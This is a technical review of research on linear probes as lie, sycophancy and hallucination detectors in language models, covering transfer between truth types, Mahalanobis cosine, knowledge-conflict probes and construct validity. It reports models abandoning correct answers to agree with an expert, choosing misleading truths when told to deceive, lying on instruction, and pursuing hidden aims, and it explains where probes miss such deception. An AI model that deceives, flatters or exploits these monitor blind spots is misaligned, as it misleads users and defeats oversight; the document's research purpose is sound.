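An AUROC of 0.55 on sycophantic lying is close to chance, but how to interpret it depends on how Ying and colleagues built the dataset. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and took its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favours a particular answer. The model switched from its original answer to the expert's 8.5% of the time, and these switches were counted as lies. For each lie, they created an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, in which the expert favours the model's original answer and the model repeats it.

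The model agrees with the expert in both the lies and the honest replies, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement. But the expert contradicts the model's original answer before every lie and confirms it before every honest reply. This is aliasing again, because a probe could classify every example correctly by detecting the contradiction, regardless of the model's reply. Examples in which the model keeps its original answer after the expert contradicts it would separate lying from being contradicted.

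These replies also may not all be lies. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer and learns that a professor disagrees may sincerely change their mind. The model switched less often when it was confident and when its original answer was correct, which fits this explanation. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions on which the model gave its original answer a probability above 0.5, and when they instead kept only those it had originally answered correctly. Neither filter rules out a sincere change of mind. Where the model did change its mind, a truth probe that doesn't flag the new answer is working properly.

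Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues against this explanation. Attention modules consist of many units called heads. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve open models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. A median of 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Comparisons of whole directions had found little overlap. However, probes restricted to the part of the activations that the two tasks share transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 on a Gemma model.

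This is good evidence that models register a user's mistake. However, Pandey compared activations for wrong and right opinions at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. A probe built this way could detect the mistake equally well whether the model then corrected it or went along with it.

Other evidence suggests that sycophancy involves more than falsehood. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model retracts a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. A probe identified these retractions in Gemma-3-4B with up to 99.6% accuracy, but the sycophancy direction overlapped only partly with published truthfulness directions. The most influential heads attended unusually strongly to the user's words of doubt, so the probe may partly detect social pressure.

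### Base and chat models

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model through further training known as post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the two kinds using probes trained on all the truth types except ethics. On sycophantic lying, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. (The 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 reported above partly because the probes' training settings differed.)

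They suggest that post-training moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from its representations of other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The pattern was less robust in two Qwen models than in Llama, appearing only with stronger regularization, which keeps a probe's weights small.

Pandey also found that sycophantic behaviour can change without a matching change in how well the probes transfer. Training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in a Gemma model, but the AUROC of the transferred probes stayed within 0.05 of its earlier value. A developer therefore cannot assume that a truth probe detects sycophancy better in a less sycophantic model. Even the base models' AUROC of 0.74 would be low for a monitor.

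### When true statements count as lies

Ying and colleagues built the expectation-inverted dataset by putting simple true and false sentences after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." They reason that a user who writes this expects false statements, so a true one violates that expectation and counts as a lie. But the true statement is not a lie on the usual definition, because the speaker does not represent it as false. The dataset is better understood as a test that separates literal truth from what the prompt calls for.

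The truth-type probes have an AUROC of about 0.55 on this dataset, so they don't perfectly track either literal truth or obedience to the prompt. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would rank every pair backwards, for an AUROC of 0, while one that perfectly tracked obedience would have an AUROC of 1.

The probes may have learned a mixture of truth and instruction-following. In four of the five truth-type datasets, the user says "Please tell me a fact," so a true statement also does what the user asked. Suppose the first entry of an activation rises by 1 when a statement is true, and the second rises by 1 when the statement follows the prompt. A probe trained on these datasets might add the two entries.

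| Prompt | Statement | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fact | True | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Asks for a fact | False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for dishonesty | True | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for dishonesty | False | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum separates true from false perfectly under the first prompt and not at all under the second. This example is at best part of the explanation, because it predicts an AUROC of 0.5 for transfer in the other direction, where the observed figure was about 0.28. That figure suggests that probes trained on the inverted labels relied mostly on literal truth, with the sign reversed. Such a probe scores false statements as honest, so it tends to rank ordinary statements backwards.

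A low AUROC on this dataset therefore does not necessarily mean that a probe is bad at detecting lies. A probe with a perfect AUROC would flag true statements as deceptive whenever a prompt asked for false ones.

### Training on all the datasets together

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets at once, and it did well on each, roughly matching the best probe for that dataset. So a single direction can work for two datasets even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. For example, the probe for empirical truth fails on sycophantic lying, but the jointly trained probe succeeds on both.

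This does not show that the two datasets have anything in common inside the model, because a single probe can add up separate signals. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. They took this as evidence that the directions are independent. Ying and colleagues instead take the success of joint training as evidence of a general direction, though they allow that it may be a superposition of specific ones.

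The joint direction also cannot track literal truth if it succeeds on both datasets, because it would have to rank true statements as more honest than false ones on the empirical dataset and do the opposite on the expectation-inverted dataset. It might instead track whether a statement fits what the conversation calls for, which would make it a poor lie detector when a user or developer asks for lies.

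A user who only needs to monitor the kinds of deception in the training data may not care why the probe works. The reason matters for new kinds of deception, because a probe that detects a shared internal state might also work on them, while one that combines separate directions probably would not. This can be tested by leaving one dataset out of training and measuring how well the probe does on it. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially for every task, and a more complex probe did no better.

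However, six tasks may be too few. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as diverse as possible, but warn that new types of deception may still evade a probe trained this way. Someone who expects one particular type of deception could instead use a probe matched to it.

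### Erasing truth directions

The erasure experiments test more directly how much the domains share. In one, Ying and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection, the method that Boxo and colleagues used, to all the datasets together. The first direction was accurate on every dataset, from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next few were also accurate. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and finally trained probes on each dataset alone. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

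So a dataset can contain information about truth that is of no use anywhere else, which ordinary training doesn't reveal because the more general directions are also available. (When Ying and colleagues used the directions for steering, the specific ones worked better than the general one.)

In the second experiment, the researchers used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to remove the information that linear probes could use to detect one type of truth. They then trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the erased type did no better than chance, while probes for the other types did as well on their own data as before. But these other probes now transferred well to some datasets and failed completely on others, depending on which type the researchers had erased.

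Erasing the direction for one truth type did not erase the signal for all of them, so the truth types do not all use a single direction. The AUROC of 0.99 between definitional and empirical truth therefore supports a bridge law of strong correlation between the two signals, but not of identity, because an intervention can remove one and leave the other.

The experiment doesn't show how much of each signal is separate. A probe that can use 8,192 entries may reach a high AUROC even if only a faint difference remains.

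### The Mahalanobis cosine

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer because it gives every entry of an activation the same importance. If an entry hardly varies in the data, a probe's weight on it makes almost no difference to the scores. Ying and colleagues therefore compared directions with the Mahalanobis cosine,

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the weight vectors of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. If all the entries have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

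Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, so Σ = diag(100, 1), and that the two directions are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

(1·1 + 3·(−3)) / (√10 · √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

which suggests that the probes nearly contradict each other. For the Mahalanobis cosine, each product is multiplied by the variance of its entry:

(100·1·1 + 1·3·(−3)) / (√109 · √109) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

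The probes mostly agree. They give the activation (10, 1) scores of 13 and 7, and the activation (−10, 1) scores of −7 and −13. Their weights on the second entry have opposite signs, but that entry is usually too small to matter.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same data, since aᵀΣb is the covariance between those scores.

For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred probe and a probe trained on the target dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in the transferred probe's AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer, which corresponds to 35% of the variance. Ying and colleagues attribute this weak relationship to the use of ordinary cosine. A better measure would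 not change the failed transfers, which Azizian and colleagues observed directly in the AUROCs.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores in each follow a bell curve, then

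AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the target dataset's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, then

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Both curves are S-shaped and flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine.

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | AUROC from the straight line |
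|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte confirmed the relationship in three models, at several layers, and for datasets unrelated to truth. R² was always above 0.93, compared with as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine. The fit was worse (R² = 0.79) when the target probe came from subtracting one class's average activation from the other's, since such a probe can be far from the best one.

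The close fit is less surprising because the measure is a correlation. When the target dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores can almost replace the labels, so another probe that correlates with its scores will also rank the labelled cases well.

The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining how well a truth probe transfers to deception than for predicting it. To compute the cosine between a truth direction and a deception direction, a researcher needs a probe already trained on deception, and therefore labelled examples of deception. A researcher who has those could test the truth probe on the examples directly, or use the deception probe instead.

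Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that an unsupervised method might find the second direction. Their example is contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method, its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, because the probes had mostly learned to detect negation.

### Misleading truths

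A perfect truth probe would miss misleading truths, but real probes may respond to more than truth. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested whether truth probes respond to misleading truths. For each of 97 questions, Berger prepared an honest answer, a lie, and a statement that is misleading but not false. For a question about what hippos eat, the honest answer is that they are herbivores, the lie is that they are carnivores, and the misleading statement is about the prey of African predators.

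Some models can deliberately choose statements that mislead without being false. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B picked the misleading option for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67. Mistral-7B did no better than chance.

Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, either alone or as replies to a question. The table shows how often each probe flagged the three kinds of answer.

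| Model | Training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single sentences | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Single sentences | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Single sentences | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With single sentences, all three probes caught significantly more lies than misleading truths. With dialogues, the gap narrowed on Llama and Gemma and reversed on Mistral, even though the labels still recorded only whether each statement was true. Berger suggests that false statements are easier to recognise as deceptive when they answer a question.

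A less encouraging explanation is that the probes may have learned to detect good answers instead of true ones, since every true statement in the training dialogues is a good answer to its question. The statement about African predators doesn't answer the question about hippos, so a probe for good answers would flag it even if nobody meant to mislead. Mistral's results fit this explanation because its probes flagged true statements more often than lies, which a truth probe should not do. But those probes were also poor at their original task, classifying only 61% to 66% of new true and false statements correctly.

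Berger also wrote the misleading answers in the probe test, rather than taking them from a model that was trying to deceive. A researcher could test whether the dialogue probes detect deception by adding true replies that fail to answer the question for innocent reasons, such as a misunderstanding, and checking whether the probes flag them as often as the misleading answers.

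## Using a knowledge-conflict probe to detect hallucination

Probes can also detect knowledge conflicts between a prompt and what the model learned in training. They can do this before the model starts its answer, so if these conflicts were reliably linked to hallucination, a developer could catch false answers before users see them.

### Why conflict seems a sign of hallucination

Many applications search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model then has two sources, the documents and what it learned in training, and can make a mistake by relying on the wrong one. For example, a model trained before an election may name the old president even though the document in its prompt names the new one.

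*ReDeEP* (2024) traces hallucinations in retrieval-augmented models to attention heads that copy from the documents contributing too little to the answer, and modules that supply remembered facts contributing too much. *InterpDetect* (2025) bases a detector on the same account, but notes that models can also rely too heavily on the retrieved text. If both errors begin with a conflict between the retrieved text and the model's remembered facts, a probe for that conflict seems like a natural early warning.

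However, a knowledge conflict is a disagreement between sources of information, while a hallucination is a fault in the output. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) treats them as separate problems with separate remedies. Knowledge conflicts also include contradictions between two documents and inconsistencies within a model's memory, which lead it to answer differently when a question is reworded (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026). The probes discussed here are meant to detect only conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory.

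### Conflict without hallucination and hallucination without conflict

All four combinations of conflict and false output are possible.

| | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contradicts memory | The model repeats a leaflet's claim that antibiotics cure colds | The model corrects the leaflet |
| The prompt does not contradict memory | The model invents a birthplace for an unknown person | The model answers a familiar question |

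A knowledge-conflict probe may miss hallucinations about things the model never learned. Suppose a user asks where a little-known botanist was born, and the model, which has learned nothing about her, answers "Leeds". The prompt makes no claim about her birthplace and the model remembers none, so nothing conflicts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or film as one it can recall facts about. Steering with these directions can make a model invent facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise decline to answer. Some hallucinations may therefore occur because the model fails to register that it doesn't know the answer.

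A knowledge conflict also doesn't always lead to hallucination, because the model may follow the correct source. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama-3-8B questions with passages that contradicted its memory. The model still gave the remembered answer about 27% of the time on one dataset and 19% on another. If the remembered answers are correct, a perfect conflict probe would flag all of these prompts, but its precision in detecting hallucination would be at most 73% on the first dataset and 81% on the second.

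Precision also depends on which source is right more often. Suppose a model answers 200 prompts where the document conflicts with its memory and 200 where there is no conflict. It follows the document in 140 of the conflicts and its memory in the other 60, and it gives 20 false answers to the prompts without a conflict. The table shows how well a perfect conflict probe would detect the false answers.

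| In every conflict | False answers in conflicts | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document is wrong | 140 | 70% | 88% | 0.81 |
| The document is right | 60 | 30% | 75% | 0.66 |

The model favours the document equally often in both rows. Researchers usually create conflicts by putting errors into documents, as in the first row, while the situation of a company that gives a model its latest price list is closer to the second row. Among prompts with a conflict, the probe's AUROC is only 0.5 in both rows, because the probe gives all of these prompts the same score.

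Which answer counts as a hallucination also depends on the definition. Repeating the leaflet's error is a hallucination if the term means false output, but if it means output unfaithful to the supplied text, correcting the error is. The same conflict is present whether the model repeats the error or corrects it, so detecting the conflict cannot show which the model will do.

### The conflict probe and the hallucination probe

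The conflict probe comes from *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024). They used NQ-Swap, a dataset that Longpre and colleagues built in 2021 by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. For example, a passage might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each question appears once with a passage that supports the answer the model remembers and once with a passage that contradicts it. Zhao and colleagues trained logistic regressions on Llama-3-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt to distinguish the two cases.

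The conflict probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose above chance around layer 8, and peaked at 90% in layers 13 and 14. Another probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. If so, the conflict signal comes before the step that determines whether the answer is true.

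The labels also don't fully establish what the probe detects. Changing Paris to Rome makes the passage contradict the model's memory, but it may also make the passage contradict itself if a later sentence mentions France. A probe could predict the labels by detecting either contradiction.

Different types of conflict also appear at different depths in the model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) trained probes on several types and found that most reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts that required world knowledge or several steps of reasoning relied on deeper layers.

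Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) developed the hallucination probe in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*. They asked models factual questions without giving them any documents, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not contain the reference answer. They checked 100 of these labels by hand and found that 98 were right. In one example, Falcon-7B claimed that Tsar Peter I was born in 1984 and studied art history at a Croatian university.

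The classifiers were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and most used information from the first token of the response. On trivia questions, the AUROC for Falcon-7B was 0.64 with the model's output probabilities, 0.66 with attention scores and 0.70 with last-layer activations. The first token was usually a line break, so some sign of the coming error was present before the answer began.

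These questions came without documents, so the training data contained essentially no conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. If the probe also responds to conflict, then conflict must produce some of the same internal signs as ordinary mistakes.

### Testing each probe on the other property

In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) tested whether a hallucination probe and a knowledge-conflict probe can stand in for each other. They reasoned that a false answer placed in a prompt should conflict with what the model knows, so a conflict probe should flag it if hallucinations stem from knowledge conflicts.

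They first retrained the conflict probe on 9,492 NQ-Swap prompts, half with a conflict. They trained separate probes on the attention output, feed-forward output and full hidden state of each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Accuracy on NQ-Swap was about 80% at layer 13. They then gave the model questions with answers from three hallucination datasets and recorded its activations, ignoring the text it generated.

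| Dataset | Content | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | Questions and answers in 14 languages | 2,401 | 0 |
| HaluEval | Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| HaluBench | Questions from fields such as finance and medicine | 7,170 | 7,730 |

The AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Accuracy reached about 65% in a few early and late layers but dropped in layers 15 to 25, where the same probes had been good at detecting conflict. If hallucination and conflict shared a signal, these layers should have been among the best at detecting hallucination.

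Laraspata and colleagues tested whether hallucination probes can detect knowledge conflict. They trained the probes on Falcon-7B's answers to trivia questions and tested them on NQ-Swap. Probes on the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token, had an AUROC of 0.655 for hallucination but only 0.517 for conflict. Probes on attention and feed-forward activations also stayed near chance for conflict, with small peaks of about 0.55 at layers 14 and 20.

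Laraspata and colleagues conclude that the internal patterns of hallucination cannot be fully reduced to those of knowledge conflict. This is probably true, since in principle one can easily occur without the other. But the low scores in their experiments are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

### Other explanations for the low scores

One problem is that other models wrote the hallucinated answers, and Llama only read them. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that different models hallucinate on different questions, so Llama might have answered many of these questions correctly.

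A false answer in the prompt creates a knowledge conflict if Llama has learned the right answer, but not if it has learned nothing about the subject. A probe that detected conflict in any format should flag only the first case. The low scores could therefore mean that Llama hadn't learned the answers, or that the probe doesn't detect conflicts outside NQ-Swap. Neither explanation would show how conflict relates to hallucinations that Llama produces itself.

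The prompt format also changed. An NQ-Swap prompt contains a passage and a question, and the probe reads the activation just before the model answers. A hallucination prompt contains a question and a finished answer. In the other direction, the hallucination probe was trained on questions without passages and tested on questions with them.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) show in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* how much such a change can matter even when the property stays the same. They built a direction from true and false answers supplied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Probes for supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the direction had an AUROC of 0.477 when applied to the model's own answers. A direction built from the model's own answers had a cosine similarity of only −0.095 with the original one. The pilot was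 small, with 817 examples and one model, but both directions were for hallucination, so low scores like those of Laraspata and colleagues can arise without any difference between the properties.

Missing information is a less likely explanation for at least one of the datasets, because Lee and colleagues trained a probe directly on HaluEval conversations and got an AUROC of 0.963 on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Laraspata and colleagues used. The two signals also don't seem to lie at very different depths. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found that hallucination probes on Llama-3.1-8B work best between layers 13 and 18 on natural-language benchmarks, which overlaps with the best layers for detecting conflict. The conflict probe evidently used the wrong direction for these datasets, but another direction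 might still serve both properties.

Mu-SHROOM adds little to the comparison because every answer in it is a hallucination. AUROC is undefined without negative cases, and accuracy is just the share of answers that the probe flags, so a probe that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 100%. Laraspata and colleagues took similar accuracy across the dataset's 14 languages as a sign that probing is robust, but a probe that flagged half of the answers at random would also be about equally accurate in every language.

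The test in the other direction used a hallucination probe to detect knowledge conflict. The probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.655 for hallucination, so even if the two properties were the same, it could be expected to score only about 0.655 for conflict. It scored 0.517, which is clearly lower, but a better hallucination probe would make the comparison more informative.

Another limitation is that the experiments test whether conflict indicates hallucination only in Llama, and whether hallucination indicates conflict only in Falcon. In Kim's terms, these are parts of two different local bridge laws, so the results cannot show that the link fails in both directions in either model.

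### An experiment with a single format

A better experiment would use one model and one prompt format, and vary conflict separately from the truth of the answer. It could work as follows:

1. Ask the model each question several times without a document, and record which answer, if any, it consistently gives.
2. Put every question into the same template with a passage that supports the remembered answer, one that contradicts it, or one that doesn't address it. Some of the contradicting passages should be right.
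3. Record the activations at the last token of the prompt, and let the model write its own answer.
4. Label each prompt for conflict and each answer for truth.
5. Test the original NQ-Swap probe on these prompts, together with new conflict and hallucination probes trained in the same template.

The scores of the original probe would then help separate a change of format from a difference between the properties.

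| AUROC for conflict in the new format | AUROC for hallucination in the new format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near 0.5 | The probe detects conflict, which differs from hallucination |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The probe does not work in this format |
| High | High | The probe may be a usable substitute in this format |

Laraspata and colleagues measured only the second column for the conflict probe. If the original probe failed at both tasks, the new conflict probe could still show whether conflict indicates hallucination. The new hallucination probe would confirm that the activations contain enough information to detect false answers.

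If a conflict probe has a high AUROC for hallucination, researchers should also calculate the AUROC separately for prompts with and without a conflict. In the example with 400 prompts, a perfect conflict probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for false answers only because false answers were more common when there was a conflict. A probe whose AUROC stays near 0.5 in both groups can identify prompts where false answers are more likely, but not which answers are false.

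NQ-Swap contains two versions of each question, so a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The test example is then nearly identical to a training example but has the opposite label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports that this mistake reduced a conflict probe's accuracy at layer 8 from 56% to 24%.

Yen also tested an NQ-Swap probe in a new format. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to split a text into short claims before checking each one. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write biographies of well-known people, changed a year in each, and asked the model to split them into claims. When told to correct errors, the model often restored the original year. At the last layer, the probe distinguished 108 claims containing the original year from 62 containing the altered year, with an AUROC of 0.98.

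This result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The probe's AUROC at layer 22 was only 0.53, and at the last layer, 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. After correcting for the number of layers tested, Yen found that the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them.

The comparison also doesn't isolate conflict. Every altered biography contradicts what the model wrote earlier, so a probe that detected only conflict should score the two groups of claims about equally. The AUROC of 0.98 suggests that the probe was instead detecting which source the model had followed, or something correlated with that choice.

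### Hallucination directions from different datasets

Conflict probes might also fail because hallucination has no single internal signature. Lee and colleagues built a direction from each of three datasets by subtracting the average activation for factual answers from the average for hallucinated ones. The datasets were TruthfulQA, HaluEval's conversations, and FaithDial, a set of conversations meant to stay faithful to a source. Across three models, directions from different datasets had an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees), which is low but well above the 0.013 expected for random directions.

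The differences affected detection. On Mistral-7B, probes trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.931. Probes moved to a different dataset averaged only 0.703, even after adapting to 500 labelled examples from it.

Lee and colleagues consider two explanations. The datasets may contain different types of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of a source, each with its own direction. The directions may instead reflect peculiarities of the datasets, such as their templates and labelling rules. To distinguish between these explanations, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.85, about seven times the similarity between directions from separate datasets. They take this as evidence for different types of hallucination.

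But the two halves share a format and labelling rules as well as a type of hallucination, so their directions would be similar whether they reflect the type or peculiarities of the dataset. The test mainly shows that changing the topic within TruthfulQA has little effect. A stronger test would compare the same type of hallucination in two formats, and two types in the same format. If the directions were similar in the first comparison and different in the second, dataset peculiarities would be an unlikely explanation.

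Under the first explanation, a conflict probe might detect one type of hallucination and miss the others. It would most plausibly work as a substitute when a model repeats a document's false claim even though its stored knowledge contradicts it, and least plausibly when a model invents facts about people it has no information about. A test that mixes these types could hide a useful correlation within one of them.

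### Lying and hallucinating inside the model

Some experiments suggest that lying involves processes that ordinary errors do not. Huan and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" At the few formatting tokens between the user's turn and the model's answer, the middle and late layers already favoured false answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

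Huan and colleagues then disabled parts of the model to see which ones the lies depended on. Around layers 10 to 12, attention heads moved information to the formatting tokens about the question's subject and the instruction to lie. Around layer 13, the result reached the last token before the answer. The researchers did not find the same dependence on the formatting tokens when the model answered truthfully.

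They also searched for the attention heads that mattered most for lying, using questions that the model almost always got right unless told to lie. When the model was told to lie, disabling 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced its rate of false answers to roughly the rate at which it hallucinates without that instruction. This suggests that the remaining errors do not depend on these heads.

This is good evidence that instructed lies depend on something that ordinary errors don't, but it may simply be the instruction. If the 12 heads pass on the word "lie", disabling them would have the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt. Huan and colleagues report that disabling the heads also reduced deception in longer conversations, which makes this explanation less likely where the prompt contains only an incentive to lie. They did not run a more direct test, which would compare a lie with a hallucination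 that gives the same false answer to the same question.

Lies and hallucinations may also differ in what the model knows. On some models, the knowledge direction of Al Zami and colleagues can separate false denials of knowledge from honest denials with the same wording, so it might also separate lies from hallucinations caused by ignorance. But Simhi and colleagues found that models often answer incorrectly even when they have the required knowledge. A knowledge direction should give such an error about the same score as a lie, because the model knows the answer in both cases.

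The signal is also fragile. Al Zami and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama and Mistral trained to know a user's gender but deny knowing it. The signal beat random directions by only a few hundredths of AUROC on Llama and did not beat them on Mistral.

A knowledge conflict can make it harder to tell whether a model is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that some prompts change what a model believes. A model that repeats the antibiotics leaflet after giving the correct answer elsewhere may have accepted the leaflet's claim, in which case it is not lying. A conflict probe could detect the contradiction without showing whether the model still represents the claim as false when it answers.

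### Conflicts between stated and actual aims

"Conflict" can also mean a mismatch between a model's stated aims and the aims that guide its behaviour. For example, a model might say it is trying to help a customer choose the best insurance policy while steering them towards the most expensive one. This is closer to strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues distinguish from being wrong, hallucinating, and knowingly saying something false without intending to deceive.

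A knowledge-conflict probe is not designed to detect this mismatch. Every document about the insurance policies could agree with what the model remembers, so there would be no knowledge conflict even though the model's stated aim differed from its actual one. A model with no hidden aim may also face a knowledge conflict whenever someone gives it an outdated document.

Even a reliable detector of conflicting aims would miss some dangerous models, because a model with bad but consistent aims may not show such a conflict.

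## How to test whether a probe responds to the wrong property

A probe can rank labelled examples almost perfectly and still respond partly to something other than the property it is named after. Psychologists face the same problem when they test for traits they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. In the 1950s they identified kinds of evidence that can show what a test score reflects, and the same kinds apply to probes.

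### Convergent and discriminant evidence

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, for instance, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

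One way to find out is to threaten the students with a financial loss instead, because ambition should then matter much less. Another is to check what else the test correlates with. In the example, it correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl use the term construct validity for whether a score reflects the trait its users take it to measure.

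Cronbach and Meehl argue that the evidence for an established test also supports a new one only if the two correlate so highly that almost none of the reliable variation in either is independent of the other. Probes for related safety properties rarely come close to this level of correlation. Cronbach and Meehl were replying to two other psychologists, who had suggested that it was enough for the new test to predict scores on the established one.

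Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not correlate too highly with tests of other traits. Their classic example of a failed test is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. There was therefore little reason to think social intelligence was a separate trait.

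Scores also depend on how a property is measured. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. The method evidently affected the scores much more than the trait did. For a probe, the prompt format is part of the method. A truth probe's scores on plain sentences should therefore agree with its scores on the same claims in dialogues, which a researcher can check only by testing both formats.

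### Two scores with the same AUROC

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves that a perfect AUROC is not discriminant evidence. Let T be 1 if a text has the property the probe should detect and 0 if it does not, and let N be 1 or 0 in the same way for a nuisance. Now compare two scores,

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN

where α is a number between 0 and 1.

| T | N | s₁ | s₂ | s₂ when α = 0.8 |
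|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + α | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | α | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Under s₂, every text with the property scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both s₁ and s₂ therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have an AUROC of 1. But changing N from 0 to 1 while T stays the same raises s₂ by α and has no effect on s₁. With α = 0.8, the nuisance changes s₂ by 80% as much as the property does.

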